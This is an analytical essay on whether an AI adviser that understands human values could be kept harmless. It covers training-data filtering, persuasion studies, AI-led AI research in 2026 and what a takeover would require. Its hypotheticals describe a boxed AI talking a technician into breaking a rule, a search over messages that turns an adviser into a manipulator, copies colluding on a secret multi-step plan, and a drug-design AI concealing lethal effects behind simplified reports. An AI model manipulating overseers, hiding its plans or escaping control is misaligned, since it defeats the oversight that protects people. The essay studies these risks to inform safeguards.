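Rathi and Radford separated medicine from biology in AI models with little loss. Those fields seem at least as closely related as engineering and scheming, which Ruthenis thought developers couldn't separate. If Ruthenis's claim is that a model must have every skill that resembles the useful ones, the experiment refutes it, at least for small models.

But Ruthenis meant only the capacity to acquire skills, which seems to have survived the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract but not without it. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract, so they could still understand and use facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking did interfere with this ability, so the team combined it with filtering, but no defence withstood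 further training together with access to the abstract. An AI that can search the internet could also look up whatever its developers had filtered out.

Facts are the easiest thing to remove from a model's training data, because they come from a small number of documents and a model usually can't work them out from the rest. For example, it can't learn the correct dose of a drug from poetry or football reports. Planning is harder to remove because it appears in many kinds of text, including recipes, divorce cases, war memoirs and advice to new parents. Developers can filter out documents that contain the word "pathogen", but no list of words identifies the passages that teach a model to anticipate an opponent. Many of those passages also teach it what people want, so a filter strict enough to stop a model from learning strategy might leave it with very little understanding of human values.

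O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar limit. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team thinks this is because filtering works for precise knowledge but not for a *propensity*, a general tendency to behave in some way, which a model can learn without any particular fact. A reasoning skill is neither a fact nor a propensity, but like a propensity it is spread across many kinds of text. The experiments on weapons and medicine are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer could remove such a skill.

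They also used models far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model might reconstruct missing facts from hints, or learn them from the few passages that a filter missed. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in the English documents it was trained on. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better on larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest model was smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and the subject they filtered out, medicine, takes more than a few passages to learn.

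Programming lies somewhere between medicine and planning. A model can't guess the rules of Python, and source code is easy to recognise, so developers could probably train an adviser that had never seen any. It would still learn to break a job into steps from care plans and cookery books, so it might learn to program quite quickly if someone gave it a Python manual. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs a model on its own computers could let it consult a library of sensitive material only when it is working for trusted users. The developers of a care-home adviser could keep programming manuals in such a library and never give the adviser access.

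## Whether understanding people brings the ability to manipulate them or to program AI

Premise 3 lists manipulating people and programming AI together as cognitive tasks, but they relate differently to understanding people. Manipulation seems to follow naturally from understanding, because both involve predicting how people will react, while programming has no such obvious connection. However, an AI care-home adviser that had never seen a programming manual could still ask somebody for one. If understanding people also made it good at manipulating them, withholding the manuals would achieve very little.

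### From predicting people to moving them

In the comments on Rob Bensinger's 2013 reply to Loosemore, readers discussed keeping a powerful AI in a "box", where it could affect the world only by answering questions, and asking it how to build a friendly AI. One commenter thought this would be very dangerous. To plan an AI that would satisfy people, the boxed AI would need to predict their reactions, which would require a detailed model of them or the ability to build one. It could use the same model to predict what its developers would do after reading each possible answer, and choose the answer that led them to do what it wanted. The commenter called this a weak form of controlling people by talking to them, and thought a patient speaker could turn people into terrorists over several years through conversation alone, or faster if they relied on the speaker for information.

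A speaker who can predict people perfectly knows how likely a person is to do what the speaker wants after receiving each possible message. The speaker then only has to pick the message most likely to work.

Honest communication can involve the same calculation. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with a new theory of physics might simulate its readers to find the best way to explain the theory. A good teacher also chooses words by predicting their effect, but does so to help the listener understand, rather than to make them comply as a manipulator would. So if we want an adviser to explain itself clearly, we can't make it safe by removing its ability to predict how people will react to what it says.

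Someone replied that an accurate model of something doesn't let you do whatever you like with it. A person who knew everything about physics couldn't walk through walls, and a boxed AI couldn't make its developers forget why they had boxed it.

Suppose the care-home adviser wants a technician to connect it to the internet, which is against the rules. If it says nothing, there is a 2% chance that he will do it anyway. The adviser knows exactly how likely he is to agree after any message it could send, and the best message raises the chance to 5%. No other speaker with the same choice of messages could do better. The adviser will still fail 19 times out of 20, because the technician knows the rule and likes his job, and nothing it can say would usually outweigh these reasons.

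A 5% chance that a technician agrees can be a serious danger or almost none, depending on how many technicians have to agree. If each decides independently and any one of 20 could make the connection, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. If three technicians all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or one in 8,000.

The 5% figure is invented, and someone who thinks people are easier to manipulate could choose 90%. The commenters had little evidence to settle this. One cited a role-playing game in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The other replied that nobody had seen the transcripts, and suspected that the "AI" had won by being so unpleasant that the other player gave up. A real developer could instead leave the room or turn the AI off.

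Besides prediction, influence needs at least the following:

- A search over messages. Something has to produce candidate messages and compare their predicted effects.
- Access. The message has to reach somebody who can do what the speaker wants.
- Time. The speaker may need to learn about the listener and follow up a first attempt. A technician who refuses on Monday may have reported the request by Tuesday.
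- A movable listener. At least one of the available messages has to make a real difference to what the person does.

Developers can restrict the adviser's access and time without making it understand people any less. They can also restrict its search, which Armstrong discusses in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagines people inspecting possible futures and choosing the one they like best. An unlimited search will tend to find a future that is exceptionally good at seeming good, which is the problem Soares raised about powerful planners. Armstrong calls such a future a "marketing world", and the search can find one even if nobody intends to deceive.

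A search over messages could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a program writes a million descriptions of a plan to cut the care home's evening staff, and keeps the one that the adviser predicts the residents' families will like most. That description will probably leave out whatever would have worried them. Together the program and the adviser manipulate the families, even though the adviser only predicts reactions, as its developers intended, and the program needn't understand anything about families.

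Armstrong suggests weaker searches, such as accepting the first option that is good enough. He also gives the example of choosing among the futures that 25 yes-or-no decisions could produce. He thinks these 2<sup>25</sup> futures, about 33 million, are too few for a marketing world to be likely, as long as none of the decisions releases an AI that is itself trying to win the inspectors' approval. Developers could similarly restrict what an adviser can say. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>800</sup> strings of 200 words, but an adviser that can say only "most people would object" or "most people would not object" has two possible answers. It could still mislead people by giving the wrong verdict, but it couldn't tailor an argument to the technician.

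For language models, some of the search happens during training. Developers commonly train these models to give answers that people rate highly, which favours whatever earns a high rating, including flattery. This may partly explain why the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' comparison were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. A model trained this way might have manipulative habits even if it doesn't compare any messages during a conversation.

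### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) investigated how far conversation can persuade a listener, using four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, in points, compared with the control group.

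| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among listeners who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

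The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

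These results are strong evidence that an AI adviser would be at least as persuasive as the people supervising it, but much weaker evidence that it could get a technician to break a rule. A listener who changes a rating or gives away 21 pence risks nothing, whereas the technician risks his job. The researchers also gave the AI access to listeners and time with them by paying volunteers to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it would be difficult to hold somebody's attention for 14 minutes outside a paid survey, and that platforms can restrict who can contact whom.

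### Whether it helps to know the listener

If the AI persuaded people because it understood them better than the debaters did, the experiments would support the inference from understanding to manipulation. But much of its advantage seems to have come from writing longer replies faster. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one experiment, the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

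The restrictions didn't change what the AI knew about people, so those 4.2 points came from the amount it could write. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of humans and AIs. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Listeners' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

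In 71% of the study's human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, which suggests that attention to the listener may not help. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves, and a person can appeal to somebody's values without understanding them. The AI might also have adapted its facts to what the listener said. A better test would give the AI a lot of information about randomly chosen listeners and very little about the others.

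Making many claims could even substitute for understanding the listener. One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues consider is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the argument a particular listener will accept. Suppose there are 100 arguments for a proposal and each listener would be moved by only one of them. A persuader who knows nothing about the listener and uses 12 arguments at random will find the right one in 12% of conversations, and one who uses 37 will find it in 37%. A persuader who understood the listener perfectly would succeed every time with a single argument.

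If persuasion works like this, a better model of the listener could make an AI much more persuasive, even though the AI in these experiments may have done well without one. Limiting an AI to short messages would also be a poor safeguard if it knew its listener well. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as coached debating champions.

Understanding a person's values is only part of predicting how they will respond to a message. The adviser may know that the widow would hate to lose the evening staff and that her son would object on her behalf, but not know which sentence would get him to sign the consent form. He might sign because the letter arrived on a busy day or because the form looked routine. A con artist who sends the same letter to 10,000 people needs to know very little about any of them, so manipulation can succeed with little understanding of values. Sotala's charismatic acquaintance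 similarly got on well with people while misunderstanding why they cried. Better understanding would make a manipulator more dangerous, but it wouldn't make an adviser start manipulating people.

### Programming as a different skill

Bensinger argued that programming and judging human values are different skills, because humans can rewrite software productively but can't work out exactly what humanity would want. He gave several reasons to expect AI to learn programming earlier. Far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it share our values, and greater capability helps with almost any goal. It is also easier to give a machine feedback on its capability. A machine can change a program, run it to see whether it is faster, and try again thousands of times. It has no similar way to check its answer to an ethical dilemma.

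The point about feedback is good, but the comparison is uneven because Bensinger sets ordinary programming ability against a perfect account of idealised values, which is level 3 of understanding human values and beyond any human. An AI can reach level 1 without advanced programming ability. GPT-4 did so in 2023, when its programming was far below the level needed for independent AI research.

His argument also doesn't show that an AI could understand human values without being able to program well, which is what a harmless adviser would have to do. It implies only the reverse, that an AI could program well without understanding values, like the saboteur in the first section. One skill can depend on another even if the second doesn't depend on the first. For example, nobody can read a novel without being able to read words, though a child can learn to read single words before being able to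 follow a novel.

There is little sign that moral judgement depends on programming ability, since Delphi can make moral judgements without being able to program, and so can nurses who have never written code. If anything, programming depends on understanding people, because a programmer who understands what clients care about can work out requirements they forgot to mention. That would be a reason to expect good programmers to understand people, but it wouldn't suggest that good judges of people can program.

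### What AI did in AI research in 2026

Premise 4 requires more than ordinary programming, because a seed AI must be able to do AI research. In 2026 several organisations tried to measure how close AI had come to being able to do this.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement), and means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. At level 5, the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached level 5 in any of the work it measured.

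Anthropic calls the index a prototype and compiled it from its own records, including Slack messages. Such figures call for caution. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's earlier case about the risks of automated AI research and thought it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The new index uses work records, so it may not have the same faults, but the company is still measuring itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

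In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI effort for every working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to AI, not how many researchers the AI could replace. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In more than half of the AI's successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once.

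Both companies were measuring AI that worked alongside their own researchers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what AI could do with much less help. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for its own usage, and separate computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the model's papers as if for a leading conference and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

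The AI agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their research judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole amount in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same weaknesses.

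Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They also don't claim that AI progress must depend on research this open-ended. Much of that progress may come from improving results on a known measure, which AI already does well.

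The results fit Bensinger's point about feedback. An agent can check within minutes whether it has repaired a machine, but it has no quick way to test whether a question is worth another week of work.

The study also produced a small example of an AI understanding people's judgements without having the skill to meet their standards. Each agent could ask a copy of the model to review its paper. The reviews never recommended acceptance, and they listed many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they still couldn't do research that the experts would accept.

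This example is limited because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviews were also kinder than the human ones and gave serious and minor faults equal weight. An AI that knew which faults mattered most might have done better research. An adviser at level 2 also needs to judge which considerations matter, so improving that judgement might help with both. This is probably the best argument for a real link between understanding values and doing AI research, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

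Even if the link exists, an adviser with good judgement would still have to learn how AI systems work and how to build them before it could do AI research, and its developers could try to withhold that information. Extracting a program by asking the adviser a thousand questions about right and wrong wouldn't remove this requirement, because the method works only if the adviser already knows which programs are correct.

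Turning the adviser into a manipulator would be much easier. A short program could generate messages, query the adviser about how a particular person would react to each, and send the most effective one. The adviser would need no new knowledge. Neither skill follows from understanding human values, but manipulation needs only a search over possible messages and a person to send them to. Developers who want a harmless adviser therefore have to control who can query it and what they can do with its answers.

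## What taking over the world would require beyond understanding

An adviser that someone has turned into a manipulator, or that has learned to program from a manual, is still far from being able to take over the world. According to Premise 4, an AI can take over if it programs, persuades and plans well enough, so the premise depends almost entirely on what "well enough" means.

### One person against everybody else

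A person can have every ability in premise 3 and still be unable to take over the world. Suppose a woman judges other people shrewdly, does AI research for a living and once ran a winning election campaign. She has one body, about 16 waking hours a day and perhaps 50 working years. Many of the eight billion people who might object have similar abilities. Even if she became a dictator, she would depend on soldiers and officials who could stop obeying her.

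So these abilities aren't enough at the human level, even when one mind has all of them. Defenders of premise 4 reply that an AI could think faster than she does, copy itself and improve its own design.

Commenters on Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* disagreed about how dangerous speed would make a mind. One thought that uploaded minds (computer emulations of human brains) running 1,000 times faster than ours would threaten humanity's existence, even if they were good only at what humans are good at. Another wasn't worried about chicken minds running 1,000 times faster, and asked whether the only thing stopping an average person from taking over the world was that people don't live to 75,000. Somebody replied that a fast mind is quite different from a long-lived one, and gave the example of a boxer with twice your stamina, who beats you at the end of a long, even fight,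 whereas you would hardly land a punch on one who moved twice as fast as you.

The boxing comparison shows why speed matters against an opponent, but it holds only if the boxer's fists are as fast as his mind. A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours has nearly 17 minutes to think during each second of a conversation, but it still has to wait for the other person to finish a sentence, and a lorry bringing it equipment still takes all day. Its advantage is greatest in a contest entirely inside computers. The objection about the chicken is also fair, because speed multiplies only the abilities a mind already has.

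### What ten thousand fast copies could do

An AI could be numerous as well as fast if it could copy itself. *AI risk*, a short introduction on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that trains copies of itself in different skills and links them into a "super-committee" with the equivalents of Edison, Plato and Napoleon.

Suppose there are 10,000 copies of an AI that is as capable as a good office worker and ten times as fast. If they keep office hours, in a year they do 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 worker-years of labour, about as much as a very large company. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that never stopped would do about 440,000 worker-years.

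But faster workers and extra workers have different effects. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times the normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. We can write the time a project takes as

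*T* = *W* + *S*/*s* + *P*/(*n* · *s*),

where

- *W* is the time spent waiting for the outside world, such as deliveries, experiments and other people's replies.
- *S* is the thinking that has to happen in order, measured in hours at human speed.
- *P* is the thinking that workers can divide among themselves, also in hours at human speed.
- *n* is the number of workers.
- *s* is their speed compared with a human's.

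Take a project with *W* = 1,000, *S* = 1,000 and *P* = 100,000. One person needs 102,000 hours. A company of 100,000 people needs 1,000 + 1,000 + 1 = 2,001 hours, and the 10,000 fast copies need 1,000 + 100 + 1 = 1,101. The copies take a little over half as long as the company because they spend most of their time waiting. If the project involves only 10 hours of waiting, the company needs 1,011 hours and the copies need 111, so the copies are about nine times as fast. Such an AI should therefore have a much bigger lead at finding flaws in software than at building a factory.

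The formula also assumes that extra workers always have something useful to do. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor, which would mean total output had hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or absorb most of what other scientists produce.

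Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. After he published a simple experiment, his next one had to be substantially more complicated, and the one after that far more complicated still. The other theory seems to imply that progress would continue at the same rate if we cut science back to its size in the 1700s, and he doubted that it would. AI copies that shared their memories might avoid the organisational problem, but they would find the remaining discoveries as hard to reach as any other worker of the same ability would.

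### Why companies haven't taken over

Companies with more than 100,000 workers already exist, and none has taken over the world. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) cites this as a reason to doubt the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. A large company can do things that no individual can, and its goals differ from everybody else's. If greater abilities and different goals were enough to make AI an existential risk, large companies should be one too.

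Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company employs a small part of the population, its employees only partly share its aims, and coordinating them takes a lot of effort. AI systems, by contrast, could keep improving, and Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building stronger ones because people want to do difficult things, and competition makes those things harder. For example, if one party uses an AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs an AI good enough to beat it. Jenner and Treutlein don't claim that an AI slightly more capable than a person could take over.

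Companies are also slow. When somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react no faster than any other person could. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the company's greater intelligence went into the store's procedures, perhaps over months or years. Copies of a single AI could have the same goals and memories, so they might act together much faster than a company does.

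These are good answers, but they change the argument. The danger now comes from unity, speed and growth, which a general intelligence may or may not have. The care-home adviser would have none of them unless somebody gave it more hardware and let its copies work together. Identical copies would also be easier to catch plotting, because a trick that exposes one will probably expose the rest, and developers who discover one copy's plan know what to look for in the others.

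*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and we should expect the most powerful organisations to be the most dangerous. Governments have conquered whole continents and built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. But no government has taken over the world either, mainly because other governments prevented it.

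An AI would also face opposition, which may get stronger. A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply accepted that some AI could have taken over the world of 2022, but argued that people will learn to control AI better and may use some AI systems to restrain others. The reader gave the example of the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, which began with 168 soldiers. A far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire, but no soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. The reader thought the main question was whether AI systems would collude. Copies of one system have a lot in common, but conspirators have to organise in secret, and many attempted coups fail because the plotters can't do this.

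One of the pair conceded that their essay hadn't dealt with this well, but expected AI to advance much faster than people learn to manage it. He also described a takeover without a coup, in which humans still legally own the economy but find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it. That could happen even if no single AI were able to defeat us. It would depend on how much people had handed over to AI, which a harmless adviser might help them notice.

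### The skills that matter most

Bostrom lists six skills that would be particularly important to an AI that wanted control of the world. The first two columns of the table below follow *Superintelligence 8*, which summarises another chapter of his book. The third column is a rough estimate of how much an understanding of people would help with each skill.

| Skill | Use in a takeover | Help from understanding people |
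|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Little |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Some, in predicting opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control | A great deal |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, and escaping control | Some, in tricking people into revealing passwords |
| Technology research | Developing weapons and surveillance | Little |
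| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest | Some, in knowing what customers want |

Bostrom calls these skills "superpowers" only when they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that out-argues champion debaters one at a time doesn't meet that standard, because taking over the world would require overcoming millions of people who can warn each other. The AI agents that entered real organisations' computer systems in 2026 didn't meet it either. They showed skill at hacking, but entering a system is much easier than keeping control of it after its owners have noticed.

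An AI might not need all six skills at the start. If it were strong at AI research, it might build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom makes a similar argument about three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Each form is best at different tasks, but Bostrom argues that any of them could eventually build the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach".

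If Bostrom is right, the level of an AI's ability matters more than the kind. A superintelligence that was bad with people could still be dangerous, since it could make itself good with them later. But this argument is about machines that are already far more capable than we are. A chess program plays far better than any human but can't use chess to learn persuasion. A narrow skill leads to other skills only if the AI can use it to develop them or to get help from someone who has them. Skill at AI research might let it develop them, while money or persuasion could get it help from people. This is another reason to worry more about an AI adviser that becomes very good at manipulation than about one that becomes very good at accounting.

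People can also take away the opportunity to use a narrow skill. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that was good only at trading shares. One feared that it could acquire trillions of dollars, which its owner could spend on developing more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets rather than let one trader dominate them, and that anyone who wanted shares would then have to sign for them on paper, in person. That seems right if everybody can see the trader's success. It would be much less reassuring if the AI hid its gains, or got its power from something people couldn't easily close, such as the internet.

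Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse. An elephant has about 267 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, although elephants need many of theirs to run their large bodies.

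Humans became powerful largely by storing knowledge and passing it on, so Davis's point is a good objection to inferring power from brain size. But AI copies that could share memories would be exceptionally good at passing on knowledge, which makes the human precedent more worrying again.

### Whether improvement would feed on itself

The woman who can't take over the world also can't redesign her brain. An AI that could redesign itself might start with ordinary human abilities and come to far exceed them. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that this process would soon slow down, because designing a better mind gets harder as the mind gets better. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's argument at length and replies to it.

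One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, explored the idea with a simple model, which we can write as follows. Suppose an AI with an intelligence of 1 can design one with an intelligence of 2, and that an AI's capacity for design work is proportional to its intelligence. If the difficulty of a design is also proportional to its intelligence, each AI designs one twice as intelligent as itself, and the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the difficulty is proportional to the *square* of its intelligence, an AI with intelligence *I* can design one with intelligence

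2√*I*.

The sequence is then 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. It gets closer and closer to 4 but never reaches it.

Branwen objects that this model gives every generation the same computing power, when a more capable AI could obtain more. If computing power doubles with each generation, and design capacity doubles with it, the sequence under the harder assumption goes back to 1, 2, 4, 8. This is a strong reply, but somebody has to build the extra chips and power stations. The time that takes is part of *W*, the waiting time in the earlier formula, so improvement could continue without being sudden. Branwen also argues that improvement only has to reach a level well above ours to be dangerous, even if it then stops. We can't determine from the model whether 4 is such a level.

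Naam's argument is one of several based on computational complexity. Many important problems become vastly harder as they get bigger. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer 1,000 times faster than ours can handle only about ten more items. On this argument, even a very powerful AI would solve only slightly larger problems than we do and gain only slightly more from solving them.

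Branwen thinks nearly every step of this argument is doubtful. Complexity theory is mostly about exact answers in the worst case, but an agent in the real world often needs only a good approximation. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The theory also ignores differences in speed between machines running the same method. For many problems, the work grows much more slowly than it does for the hardest ones. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle a problem about 32 times larger.

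A small advantage can also have large effects. In chess, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is about 2,882, and a leading chess program of 2016, Komodo, had a rating of 3,358. The formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

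However, a takeover may leave less room for error than a match. Komodo can lose two games out of five and still win the match. But suppose an AI's secret plan has 20 steps, each with a 94% chance of success, and one failure exposes the whole plan. The chance that the plan works is 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 29%. A small advantage accumulates over many steps if the AI can recover from its mistakes, but otherwise the small risks accumulate. Safeguards that shut down every copy of the AI after one detected intrusion would make recovery harder.

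Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows only that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. This defeats an argument that AI couldn't have a large advantage, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage will be or how soon AI will have it.

AI still improves under human direction. For that improvement to sustain itself, each generation of AI would have to speed up the development of the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. An AI could lead a large share of today's research and still fall short of this, because the remaining human work, the supply of chips or the time experiments take could limit how fast AI improves.

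### Danger without general intelligence

All these routes to a takeover assume an AI with a wide range of abilities or the means to acquire them. Armstrong's *An example of deadly nongeneral AI* describes an AI that has neither. It designs medicines, and its goal is to minimise human deaths 50 years from now, which it can do by reducing the number of people alive by then. Its drugs have to pass regulatory approval, which its programmers have represented as a few years in which patients don't die and their health improves somewhat. It could therefore design a drug that does well in trials and causes sterility or death later. It wouldn't have to persuade anybody or understand what a regulator is.

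One reader objected that an AI which doesn't model human minds wouldn't hide anything, so its operators could ask for a full description of what the drug does, see the problem and change the goal. Armstrong replied that every explanation simplifies. If the operators keep rejecting drugs whose descriptions sound alarming, they may eventually accept one whose description leaves out the alarming part. The AI might also report only an estimated fall in mortality, and nobody would realise that the estimate was lower because there would be no people left.

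Another reader doubted that a narrow AI could understand "mortality" at all, since even doctors find the line between life and death unclear. Armstrong thought an AI designing drugs could manage with a crude test, such as whether the heart has stopped. This is probably right, and it means an AI can be dangerous to people while knowing almost nothing about what they value.

The example requires a very badly chosen goal and people who give a new drug to much of the world without learning its long-term effects. Armstrong himself considers this AI less threatening than a general one, which could plan for human countermeasures. It also doesn't take over the world in the sense of premise 4, because it never controls anything, but it would still poison people.

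A person using a narrow AI can supply the general intelligence it lacks. In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Wei Dai pointed out that this makes the person and the tool together much more dangerous than the tool alone. For example, a program that only designs viruses may have a user with much larger ambitions. Another commenter expected such tools to reach the wrong hands eventually. Someone asked Dai why, if one narrow AI could kill everyone, a different one couldn't stop all its competitors. Dai found it hard to imagine a narrow AI that could do this without also being usable as a weapon, for instance to destroy another country's infrastructure. He expected an arms race once it existed.

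Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* applies the same reasoning to more recent systems. An expert who wants to make a biological weapon only needs a model that is good at biology. The article says, however, that loss of control does depend on artificial general intelligence.

Most narrow systems plausibly could not take over the world. An AI that can only design drugs, for example, has no way to defend its position once people turn against it. The most likely exception is a system that specialises in AI research, because it might build the abilities it lacks. Its developers could have good reason to think it knew nothing about human values, and they might be right until it built a successor that understood them.
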